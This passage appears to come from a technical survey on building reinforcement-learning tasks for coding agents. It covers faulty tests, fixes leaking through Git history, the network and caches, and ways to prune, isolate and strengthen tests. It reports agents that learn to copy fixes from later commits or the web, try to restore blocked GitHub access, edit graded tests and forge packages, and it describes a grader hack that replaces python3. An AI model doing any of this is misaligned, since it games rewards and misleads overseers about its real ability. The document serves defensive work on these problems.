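These percentages also include tasks with loose tests. The engineers considered low test coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Without those tasks, the two rates are about 25% and 23%. The remaining faults are over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, any of which can cause an agent to fail even though it did what it was asked.

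Most mined training tasks come from pull requests, as the benchmark tasks do, so they should have the same kinds of fault, but probably at different rates. Faults could be more common in training sets because most large ones rely on automatic checks, while people reviewed the tasks in both benchmarks before release. But the changes in SWE-Bench Pro are unusually large, averaging 107 lines across four files, while the median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines. Larger changes tend to introduce more functions and messages whose exact form the tests may require, so smaller changes could make faults less common in training sets. Tasks made by injecting bugs should have fewer naming problems, because the functions and their tests existed before the bug.

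Over-strict tests are also more common in some training sets than in others. Counts from Liu and colleagues imply that 8% of R2E-Gym's usable tasks have them, compared with 23% of SWE-rebench V2's.

The share of faulty tasks is also a poor measure of the harm they do. If every rollout fails, the task wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. Liu and colleagues normally retire a task after all eight of its rollouts fail on three consecutive appearances, but keeping such tasks in training made no clear difference to the model's score. Tasks that reject only some correct patches may do more damage, because they reward the rollouts that happen to match the developer's choices and penalize the rest.

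## Keeping the answer out of the agent's reach

If the agent can find the fix in its environment and copy it, a task can teach the wrong skill even when the issue is clear, the gold patch is correct and the tests are well made. The copied patch resolves the issue and receives a reward of 1, but the model has practiced looking up a fix instead of working one out. The two-run check and the searches for wrong patches miss this defect because they test what a patch does, not how the agent obtained it.

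### How the fix gets into the environment

| Place | Why the answer is there | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits | The builder copies the project's whole history, then goes back to the commit before the fix | Mined |
| Earlier commits | The builder adds the bug to working code, so the clean version comes first | Injected bugs |
| Network | The project is public, and so are the merged pull request and later releases | Both |
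| Installed packages and caches | The image holds a second copy of the project without the bug | Both |
| Test files | The grading tests are in the snapshot, or the grader runs files that the agent could edit | Mainly injected bugs |

Git, the program that records a project's versions, keeps every commit in a hidden directory. Checking out an old commit changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in place. In the training images that Liu and colleagues describe, the main branch is typically thousands of commits ahead of the snapshot, and an agent can read those commits without network access.

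*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces wider awareness of the problem to issue 465 on SWE-bench's public tracker, which Kahn and four colleagues opened in September 2025 under the title "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation". The maintainers then removed later commits from their images, but this did not fix every related dataset. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that built the images for SWE-bench Multilingual cleaned the history of Python projects but left it intact for other languages. After the researchers removed that history on all 300 tasks, none of eight models scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. If the cleanup had made no difference, some of the eight should have gained by chance.

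SWE-Bench Pro's images still contain the fix, and Liu and colleagues report the same problem in most of the training data they used. A builder who reuses a published training set should therefore assume that its repository history needs pruning.

When a bug is injected, the working code comes before the buggy code. If the builder commits the bug on top of the working code, the previous commit contains the gold patch, so removing later commits doesn't hide it. Tao and colleagues therefore delete the entire history of their injected-bug tasks and leave a single snapshot of the buggy code. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, do the same in a system where one model both writes and repairs the bugs.

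The clean code can also survive outside the history. If the builder installed the `parse_duration` library without development mode before injecting the bug, a working copy is still among the installed packages. *DeNovoSWE* (2026), in which an agent must write a whole repository from its documentation, describes a cleanup that removes local caches and installed copies as well as the history. File dates can also help an agent, because a recent date shows which file the builder changed. *RepoClean* (2026), which builds tasks by putting obsolete code back into projects, gives all visible files the same timestamp.

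### What agents learn when the history is open

A model that occasionally looks up the answer can learn to do so routinely during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without pruning the Git history. About 5% of its rollouts used a Git command that reached past the snapshot at step 10, and 99% did by step 200. This behavior added 0.30 to the mean reward, so the training curve would have looked like rapid progress.

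The coding-model company Poolside noticed the problem through a similar curve. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, while scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly. The cause was again unpruned repository history. After Poolside fixed the images, agents still looked for solutions on GitHub, in web archives and in package registries.

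The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes removing remote links, branches and tags from repositories before training. In later stages of reinforcement learning, agents tried to restore the connection to GitHub or download the project's history again.

Some models gain little from an open Git history. *SWE-Master* reports that its model's score fell slightly when the restriction on Git commands was lifted. The paper suggests that the model never learned to use such lookups well because they had been blocked throughout training. Tao and colleagues also found only a small effect when a fixed model generated trajectories for fine-tuning. On 100 tasks, closing the history lowered the share of valid trajectories from 31% to 30%, a difference of one task. A builder who tests for leaks only with a model that has not yet been trained on the tasks could therefore conclude that leaks hardly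 matter, even though the model may learn to search the history for answers during training.

### Sixty trials with and without isolation

To measure the effect on evaluation, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-Bench Pro trials in each of two settings: a default setting that left the history and the network open, and an isolated setting that pruned the history and blocked outbound traffic.

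| | Default | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Trials resolved | 39 (65%) | 30 (50%) |
| Trials that used a leak | 19 | 0 |
| Found the fix in the history | 17 | 0 |
| Obtained source code over the network | 7 | 0 |
| Read the grading tests | 13 | 0 |

The last three rows add up to 37 in the default setting because one trial can use several routes. Isolation closed only the history and the network, yet it also stopped agents from reading the grading tests, so agents must have found the tests through those two routes. This makes sense for a mined task, because the commit that contains the fix usually contains the new tests too.

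The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the trials are independent, the 15-point difference in resolved trials has a standard error of about 9 points. Zero leaks in 60 isolated trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 5%.

All 19 trials that used a leak were among the 39 successes, but isolation reduced the number of successes by only nine, so the model could probably have solved about half of those tasks without the leak.

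A larger audit, which Jain conducted for Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding models, had similar results. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) examined 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8. An auditing model classified each trajectory without being shown whether the patch had passed. By its classification, the agent found the merged pull request or the fixed file on the web in 57% of the trajectories and took the fix from the repository's history in 9%. Among successful trajectories, 63% had retrieved the fix.

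Jain then repeated the benchmark with a single-commit history and restricted network access:

| Model | Standard setting | Strict setting | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The gaps also depend on the prompt. Attempts to retrieve the fix became more frequent when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping.

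If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were lookups, it retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. The drop in score measures the harm to a benchmark, but the number of lookups matters more for training, because each one earns reward for retrieval, even on a task the model could have solved.

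The two studies differ on which route agents use most. In the 60 trials, the history accounted for more cases than the network, but in Jain's audit the web accounted for far more than the history. The studies used different models and settings, and a builder has no good reason to close only one route.

### Pruning the history and checking the result

Liu and colleagues prune a mined task's history in five steps:

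1. Detach the snapshot from its branch, so that deleting the branch does not affect it.
2. Delete every branch and tag.
3. Remove every link to a remote copy of the project.
4. Clear Git's log of earlier positions.
5. Permanently delete all commits that are no longer connected to the snapshot.

The last step is easy to overlook. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) points out that Git can still retrieve a commit by its identifier after its branch has been deleted. The commit is gone only once Git deletes its stored data.

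Pruning can also fail silently. Liu and colleagues let the rollout continue if a pruning step fails, so that a slow cleanup does not stop training. In one run, they discovered only after 240 training steps that nothing had been pruned. They now check that no branches, tags or remote links remain, but that check would still pass if only the last pruning step had failed. *Code Isn't Memory* checks for the later commits directly and cancels the run if any are left, which happened in 12 runs. A test like this is simple to add for mined tasks, because the original pull request identifies the commit that must be absent.

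Removing later commits leaves the earlier history, which may still contain the answer. *Code Isn't Memory* reports five runs in which an agent opened an old commit that had changed one of the files in the gold patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a bug that had reappeared in a Go library for cleaning HTML. The agent found a commit with the needed change, followed it almost line by line, and described it as the fix pattern used before.

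A single-commit repository removes this risk, but it also removes the old commits that developers often read to learn why a piece of code exists. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the history up to the snapshot. That seems reasonable for most mined tasks, since a real developer could also find and reuse an old repair. For an injected bug, the builder should always use a single commit, because the earlier history contains the exact answer.

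### Blocking the network

The simplest approach is to install everything in the image beforehand and give the agent no outside connection. The Qwen team rejected a full block because agents need the network to read documentation and install packages. Instead, it blocks any command that contains both the repository's address and the name of a common download tool, and tells the agent why. The team's manual inspection suggested that this had effectively stopped agents from looking up solutions. But the rule covers only one address, and Adams and colleagues saw agents look for solutions in many other places.

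Jain blocks all traffic by default and allows connections only to selected package registries. However, a registry may offer a release of the agent's assigned project that already contains the fix. Adams and colleagues show a trajectory in which an agent working on Astropy tried to download another release of Astropy. A registry mirror can block such downloads by excluding the project.

The block has to operate outside the container. Liu and colleagues note that an agent can change proxy settings inside the container, so they enforce the block in the surrounding network. When each container starts, it tests the block by trying to connect to three addresses that should be unreachable, and the rollout stops if any connection succeeds.

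Instructions are weaker protection. Adams and colleagues added a prompt sentence forbidding the agent to copy solutions from the internet or take them from the history. This reduced such lookups in a model particularly prone to them, but did not end them. An explicit rule also makes it fairer to penalize the agent when another model later finds a lookup in its trajectory.

### Restoring the test files

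An agent needs to run a project's tests, and in ordinary work it may need to change them. For example, `test_trailing_text` fails with the gold patch, so a careful developer would update that test. Forbidding all changes to test files would penalize good work.

An agent can earn reward by weakening a test if the grader runs the test files the agent edited. Applying the test patch restores only the files in that patch, so older files with pass-to-pass tests may still contain the agent's changes. Wei and colleagues keep a list of all the test files used in grading and restore the originals before every grading run. The list should include shared settings and helper files that affect the tests.

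Tests inside source files need separate treatment. Restoring a whole Rust file to recover its unit tests would also erase the agent's fix, so the builder has to move those tests elsewhere or leave them out of grading.

Resetting the files does not stop the agent from reading the tests in the snapshot and writing a patch to fit them. The Qwen team removes the tests that an injected bug breaks, but this helps only if the agent can't recover them from the repository's history or the network.

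### Repeating the two-run check under isolation

Each restriction can also break a sound task. Some projects calculate their version number from Git tags, so their installation or tests may fail once the tags are gone. Other tests contact a website and may fail when network access is blocked. If the builder validated the task before adding the restrictions, the stored results come from a different environment than the one the agent works in.

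The builder should therefore repeat both runs after pruning the history and blocking traffic, using the final grading script. Liu and colleagues excluded 17 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks from their evaluation, leaving 483. Isolation caused only nine of the exclusions:

| Reason for exclusion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The gold patch's tests need the network | 9 |
| Recorded test names do not match the log | 3 |
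| The image can no longer collect the tests | 2 |
| The gold patch fails its own tests | 2 |
| The tests pass before any change | 1 |

They confirmed the nine by comparing runs with and without network access. Agents had solved each task with access, but every offline rollout timed out. They kept another task that timed out in both settings, because isolation had not caused the timeouts.

The agent and the grader don't need the same restrictions, since the agent has finished working when grading begins. Jain restores the original history only for scoring, so tests that depend on it run normally. On SWE-Bench Pro, Liu and colleagues block the network while the agent works, then let the grader download packages through a controlled proxy. This allows for patches that add a dependency, which Ding and colleagues showed to be a problem in their Go tasks. All 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks remained in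 the evaluation. If the agent and grader have different settings, the builder should run the check in both, because a test that passes only for the grader would mislead an agent that runs it while working.

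## Repairing weak tests and measuring the effect on training

A builder who finds loose tests can drop the task or write better tests. Dropping is simpler, but Liu and colleagues would have lost 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks that had passed their two-run check. Their auditing model considered the gold patch a complete fix in all 5,351, so only the tests needed work.

### Writing a test against a wrong patch

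The repair starts from a wrong patch that currently earns full reward.

1. Obtain such a patch from an attacking model or from an agent's rewarded rollouts.
2. Find an input on which the patch does something the issue rules out, and write a test for it.
3. Run the test on the gold patch. It must pass.
4. Run the test on the wrong patch. It must fail.
5. Check that the test's demand follows from the issue or from the project's established public behavior, and not from details of the gold patch.
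6. Add the test to the list of grading tests. A test outside that list has no effect on the reward.

Take the patch that returns 5,400 for the exact text "1h 30m" and otherwise runs the old `parse_duration`. A model might propose these four assertions:

| Proposed assertion | Gold patch | Wrong patch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_duration("2h 15m") == 8100` | Pass | Fail | Keep |
| `parse_duration("2h 15m") == 8000` | Fail | Fail | Discard: the model added wrongly |
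| `parse_duration("45m") == 2700` | Pass | Pass | Discard: it does not catch the wrong patch |
| `_strip_spaces("2h 15m") == "2h15m"` | Pass | Fail | Discard: only the gold patch has this helper |

The two runs eliminate the second and third assertions. The fourth gets through both runs, and only step 5 stops it.

Step 5 matters because of how the all-or-nothing reward works. If $N$ is the set of added tests, the new reward is

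$$R'(p) = R(p) \prod_{t \,\in\, N} o_t(p) \;\le\; R(p).$$

Adding a test can't make a failing patch pass, so the only new error it can introduce is rejecting a correct patch. Step 3 rules this out only for the gold patch. To protect other correct patches, the builder can also run the new test on a second correct solution written independently of the first.

### Judging a test without running it

Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* tried automating this repair on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, eight of which had a confirmed wrong patch that passed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests, and a language-model judge read each one to decide whether it would block its target patch. In three of the four runs, the pipeline first ran each test on the gold patch and discarded any that failed.

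In the main run with this filter, 105 of the 111 generated tests gave a clear result on the gold patch, and 65 of the 105 (61.9%) failed. If used for grading, those 65 tests would have given the developers' own fix a score of 0. Rajan examined six faulty tests that the judge had endorsed in the unfiltered run and found a plain mistake in each. One asserted that Django's `escape()` decodes HTML entities, when it encodes them. Another passed the same argument to a function twice.

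To check the judge, Rajan ran every judged test on both the gold patch and the target patch. Across the four runs, the judge had declared 92 times that a test blocks its target. In 31 cases the runs could not settle the matter, for example because the test did not fit into the project's test file. The other 61 break down as follows:

| | Test blocks the wrong patch | Test fails on the gold patch | Test passes on both |
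|---|---|---|---|
| Run without the gold-patch filter | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Three runs with the filter | 26 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 31 | 14 | 16 |

The judge was right in 31 of 61 cases. The filter removed every test that the gold patch fails, but the judge still approved 16 tests that the wrong patch passes. Finding those 16 requires running the tests on the wrong patch.

Errors on individual tests add up quickly when a task has several wrong patches to block. In the unfiltered run, the judge marked seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

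Rajan also found two bugs in the pipeline, neither of which had produced an error message. The later repair runs read their target patches from a file that another experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches they wrote tests against were not the ones that had passed. A second script applied patches piece by piece and skipped any piece that failed to apply.

The second bug can make a useless test look effective. If the wrong patch does not apply, the new test runs on the original buggy code, fails there, and appears to reject the patch. Strict patching alone does not solve this, because none of the 25 passing patches in the audit applied with plain `git apply`. SWE-bench's grading program had applied them by falling back to the more permissive `patch`. Before running the new test, the builder should therefore apply the wrong patch exactly as the grader did and confirm that it still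 earns full reward under the original tests.

### Verified tests for wrong fixes in training data

In a later version of the pipeline, Rajan stopped using a judge and counted a repair only if both runs confirmed it. Both runs confirmed a test for 290 (90%) of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's passing trajectories and for all nine in the sample from Open-SWE-Traces. For the other 34 SWE-smith fixes, no generated test was confirmed by both runs.

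These figures, though far better than one repair in eight, are based on an easier measure. Wrong patches are counted individually, whereas in the first experiment a task counted as repaired only if the new tests blocked every known wrong patch for it.

Both counts also assume that the target patch is wrong. For the 324 fixes, this assumption rests on models' judgment. If a target patch was a valid alternative, its "repair" is an over-strict test that passed both runs.

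On eight tasks of the benchmark DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan ran the new tests on all 437 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 31, including the 12 wrong patches they were written to catch. Nobody has reviewed the other 19. Some may be correct, but some probably contain the same mistakes as the 12, which would mean that a test written against one patch can catch others.

### Strengthening tests without a stored wrong patch

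Liu and colleagues tried to repair all 5,351 of their loose tasks. The model that had audited each task received the issue, the gold patch, a shell in the container and editable copies of the graded test files. It had to identify partial fixes or shortcuts that would earn full reward, then tighten the tests to reject them. The prompt prohibited checks on private helpers, call counts, internal constants or the gold patch's exact wording.

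| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests strengthened | 4,909 (91.7%) |
| Model found the tests adequate after all | 281 |
| Original tests did not behave as expected at the start | 136 |
| Infrastructure failure | 13 |
| Model reached its limit of 200 turns | 7 |
| New tests failed the final check | 5 |

The repairs are small, with a median of about 30 added lines, and some change only one assertion. One original test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, whose author presumably meant to check for exactly one entry. In Python, the second argument of `assertTrue` is only the message to print on failure, so the test accepted any nonempty list. The model replaced the assertion with a comparison to the exact expected list.

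A larger repair was to the tests for doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code examples in documentation. The task was to make it search directories for documentation files. A patch that looked only for files ending in `.md` and `.rst` passed all 49 grading tests, although users can configure other endings. The model added four tests. One configures a custom ending, excludes `.rst`, and checks that doccmd processes files with the custom ending and skips `.rst` files.

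The final check on these repairs is weaker than the procedure above. The pipeline ran the new tests on the gold patch and on the unmodified buggy code, but not on a wrong patch. The original loose tests had already passed this check, so a repair that added nothing useful would also have passed. For 114 tasks, the model's new test was never added to the list of grading tests, so the reward may not have changed. Liu and colleagues later added a run on a wrong patch, which must receive a reward of 1 under the old tests and 0 under the new ones, but they have tried it on only 20 tasks, including doccmd. The pipeline also never ran the new tests on a second correct patch, so it did not check whether the model had followed the prompt's ban on implementation details.

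### What 404 hours of expert repair left behind

People can do this work more reliably, but they take much longer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Language models flagged suspicious tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

If all the hours went to the 200 tasks that the last two audits flagged, each task took about two hours. At that rate, reviewing the 5,351 loose training tasks would take almost 11,000 hours, not counting the time to write new tests.

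Most of the repairs did not concern what the tests check:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions reveal the tests or the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests too weak or aimed at incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

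The engineers repaired one of the 34 tasks with inadequate tests by adding a single assertion, but they wrote no new tests. The team dropped the other 33 tasks. One of these was to add a cache, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or found anything would pass.

Dan and colleagues used a strong check against over-strict tests. Whenever the engineers edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch implemented the new version. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A builder could use this kind of solution as a second correct patch when checking a new test.

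Tests that accept wrong patches got less attention than tests that reject correct ones. One of the two final audits compared the instructions with the tests and the gold patch without running anything. The other searched failed attempts for patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, so it could not find wrong patches that had passed. Before release, the team repeated the two-run check on all 642 tasks, confirming that the gold patch passes and an empty patch fails.

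It is therefore less surprising that Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks after the repair. The model had two attempts at each task, one seeing only what the agent sees and one with the tests visible. For another 35 tasks, it found a passing patch that Rajan's probes could not classify. The new tests written to confirm the 23 cases reject the patches already found, but another attack could find other patches that pass.

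Better tests also cannot help if the agent can tamper with the program that runs them. The original SWE-Bench Pro setup graded each patch in the same container the agent had used. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that earned full reward without changing any source code, by replacing the `python3` program with one that printed "PASSED". Real agents also tampered with the container, forging packages in its package cache when they could not download them. The new version copies only the agent's patch into a fresh container and grades it there, and the forged packages then failed.

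### Two comparisons that change only the training data

Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether audited tasks and stronger tests produce better agents. In each, they trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning and changed only the training data. They scored the copies on 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks with four rollouts per task. During training, they counted a task as mastered once all eight rollouts in a group passed, and then removed it from that model's training.

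| Training data | Tasks | Mastered by step 250 | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the audit kept | 7,500 | 35.3% | Ahead at all five matched checkpoints |
| Control, mostly rejected tasks | 7,500 | 23.8% | Behind at all five |
| Loose tasks with strengthened tests | 4,889 | 29.0% | 59.1% at step 200 |
| The same tasks with their original tests | 4,889 | 40.9% | At most 55.5% through step 350 |

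The first comparison supports the audit but overstates the benefit of auditing for a builder. The audit had rejected all but 657 (9%) of the control's 7,500 tasks, and those 657 were included only because R2E-Gym did not have enough rejected tasks. A builder who skipped the audit would train on the whole pool of 17,861 tasks, 42% of which passed the audit. That pool is also more than twice as large as the curated set, an advantage that is lost when the comparison uses sets of equal size. The result also cannot show how much harm loose tests did, because the rejected tasks include over-strict and mismatched tests as well as loose ones.

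The second comparison isolates the effect of the tests, since both copies trained on the same 4,889 issues and repositories. The copy with strengthened tests led at every matched checkpoint. After 200 steps, it scored 3.6 points higher than the other copy's best score in 350 steps. The standard error of such a difference due to random variation in the benchmark rollouts would be at most about 1.6 points, so the lead is probably not evaluation noise. However, a single training run can also come out well or badly by chance, and measuring that would require repeated runs with different random seeds.

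Stronger tests can help even when the model already solves a task sometimes. Suppose that three of eight rollouts fix the bug and the other five submit a wrong patch that the loose tests accept. All eight get a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the task is retired as mastered. With tests that reject the wrong patch, the average reward is 3/8. This training setup subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. Training then makes the correct fix more likely, and the task stays in use.

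This fits the mastery figures. With the original tests, the model mastered about 580 more tasks by step 250 but scored lower on the benchmark. Some of those 580 may have been real successes, because the two copies had learned from different rewards and now wrote different patches. Counting the false successes would require grading one copy's patches with both sets of tests.

All 4,889 tasks in this experiment had been labeled loose, compared with about 30% of the full pool, so strengthening the tests of an ordinary training set would presumably have a smaller effect.

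### How far the unrepaired tasks get

In a less favorable comparison from the same project, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks as published, although their audit found loose tests in 28% of the tasks they could check.

| Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Python tasks in V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 25.0% | 37.9% | 46.6% |
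| After training on raw R2E-Gym | 62.0% | 38.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| After training on the 7,500 curated tasks | 65.0% | 38.3% | 59.7% | 68.1% |

Training on raw R2E-Gym raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 14.6 points, and training on the curated tasks raised it by 17.6. On SWE-Bench Pro, curation added nothing. On the newer version, the curated model did slightly worse overall but better on the Python tasks, which implies a drop of about three points in the other languages. The model may have specialized in Python, since all the training tasks were in that language, but differences of this size could also be chance.

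Even the three-point gain is hard to attribute to curation. The curated set has twice as many tasks and draws on three collections instead of one. The two runs also differed in several training settings, including the penalty for invalid rollouts. Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose both the checkpoint and the sampling settings for each model, which tends to raise scores on that benchmark. With the raw model's sampling settings, the curated model peaked at 64.2%, a lead of 2.2 points.

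Other choices in the same project mattered at least as much. Averaging the training loss over rollouts instead of tokens lowered the mean score by 3.4 points in one test. The curated model lost 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak, while the raw model stayed near 60% from step 200 to step 440. Most of these comparisons used one run per setting.

The two results can both be true. Strengthened tests made a clear difference on a set of only loose tasks, while training on a set where fewer than half the tasks were loose produced a good model without any repair. The curated run did not use the strengthened tests, because the audit had removed the loose tasks from its training set. The most useful experiment for a builder would be to train on a full, mixed set several times with strengthened tests and several times without them.

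### A preregistered experiment on short programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more rigorous experiment on much simpler tasks. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises for 400 steps, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing tests using only the additional ones. Zhang ran each version with five different seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance.

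On 292 exercises held out from training, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weaker tests. The upper 95% bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand. The weaker tests raised the apparent reward by 8.37 points during training but had almost no measurable effect on what the model could do afterwards.

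The bound is less reassuring because both versions improved so little, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, a second set of short exercises. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the smaller MBPP gain.

The share of rewards that went to wrong programs was also modest. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests. Zhang audited all of these failing programs and found that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. Wrong programs therefore made up about 7% of those rewarded, close to the 6% share of wrong fixes in SWE-smith's trajectories.

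This share did not grow during training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and the weak tests did not catch them. All passing programs earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the wrong ones. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the additional tests, so all the positive signal in those groups went to programs that failed them. Even so, Zhang found no growth in the share when training two other small models for 800 steps, although for one of them a four-point rise would more likely than not have gone undetected.

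The experiment suggests that loose tests do not always soon teach a model to cheat, but it is much weaker evidence about repository tasks. Zhang's models wrote one short program per attempt, without tools. A repository agent can take 100 turns, run commands and explore its surroundings, so it has many more shortcuts to discover, including some that work on every task. The wrong programs in Zhang's largest group of false passes were all different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. Reading the fix from Git history does work on every task, as Liu and colleagues found when they left the history unpruned. Zhang limits the claim to models of this size, short tasks and a few hundred steps.

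Zhang's experiment does suggest a way to choose which tests to repair first. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This share predicted well which exercises would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false passes came from 18 of the 250 exercises. A builder of repository tasks could sample patches from the model about to be trained, compare the passing ones with the gold patch, and start with the tasks where wrong patches already pass. The builder would need to check each suspicious patch before writing a test against it, because some of Zhang's 18 exercises ranked high only because the additional tests were faulty.
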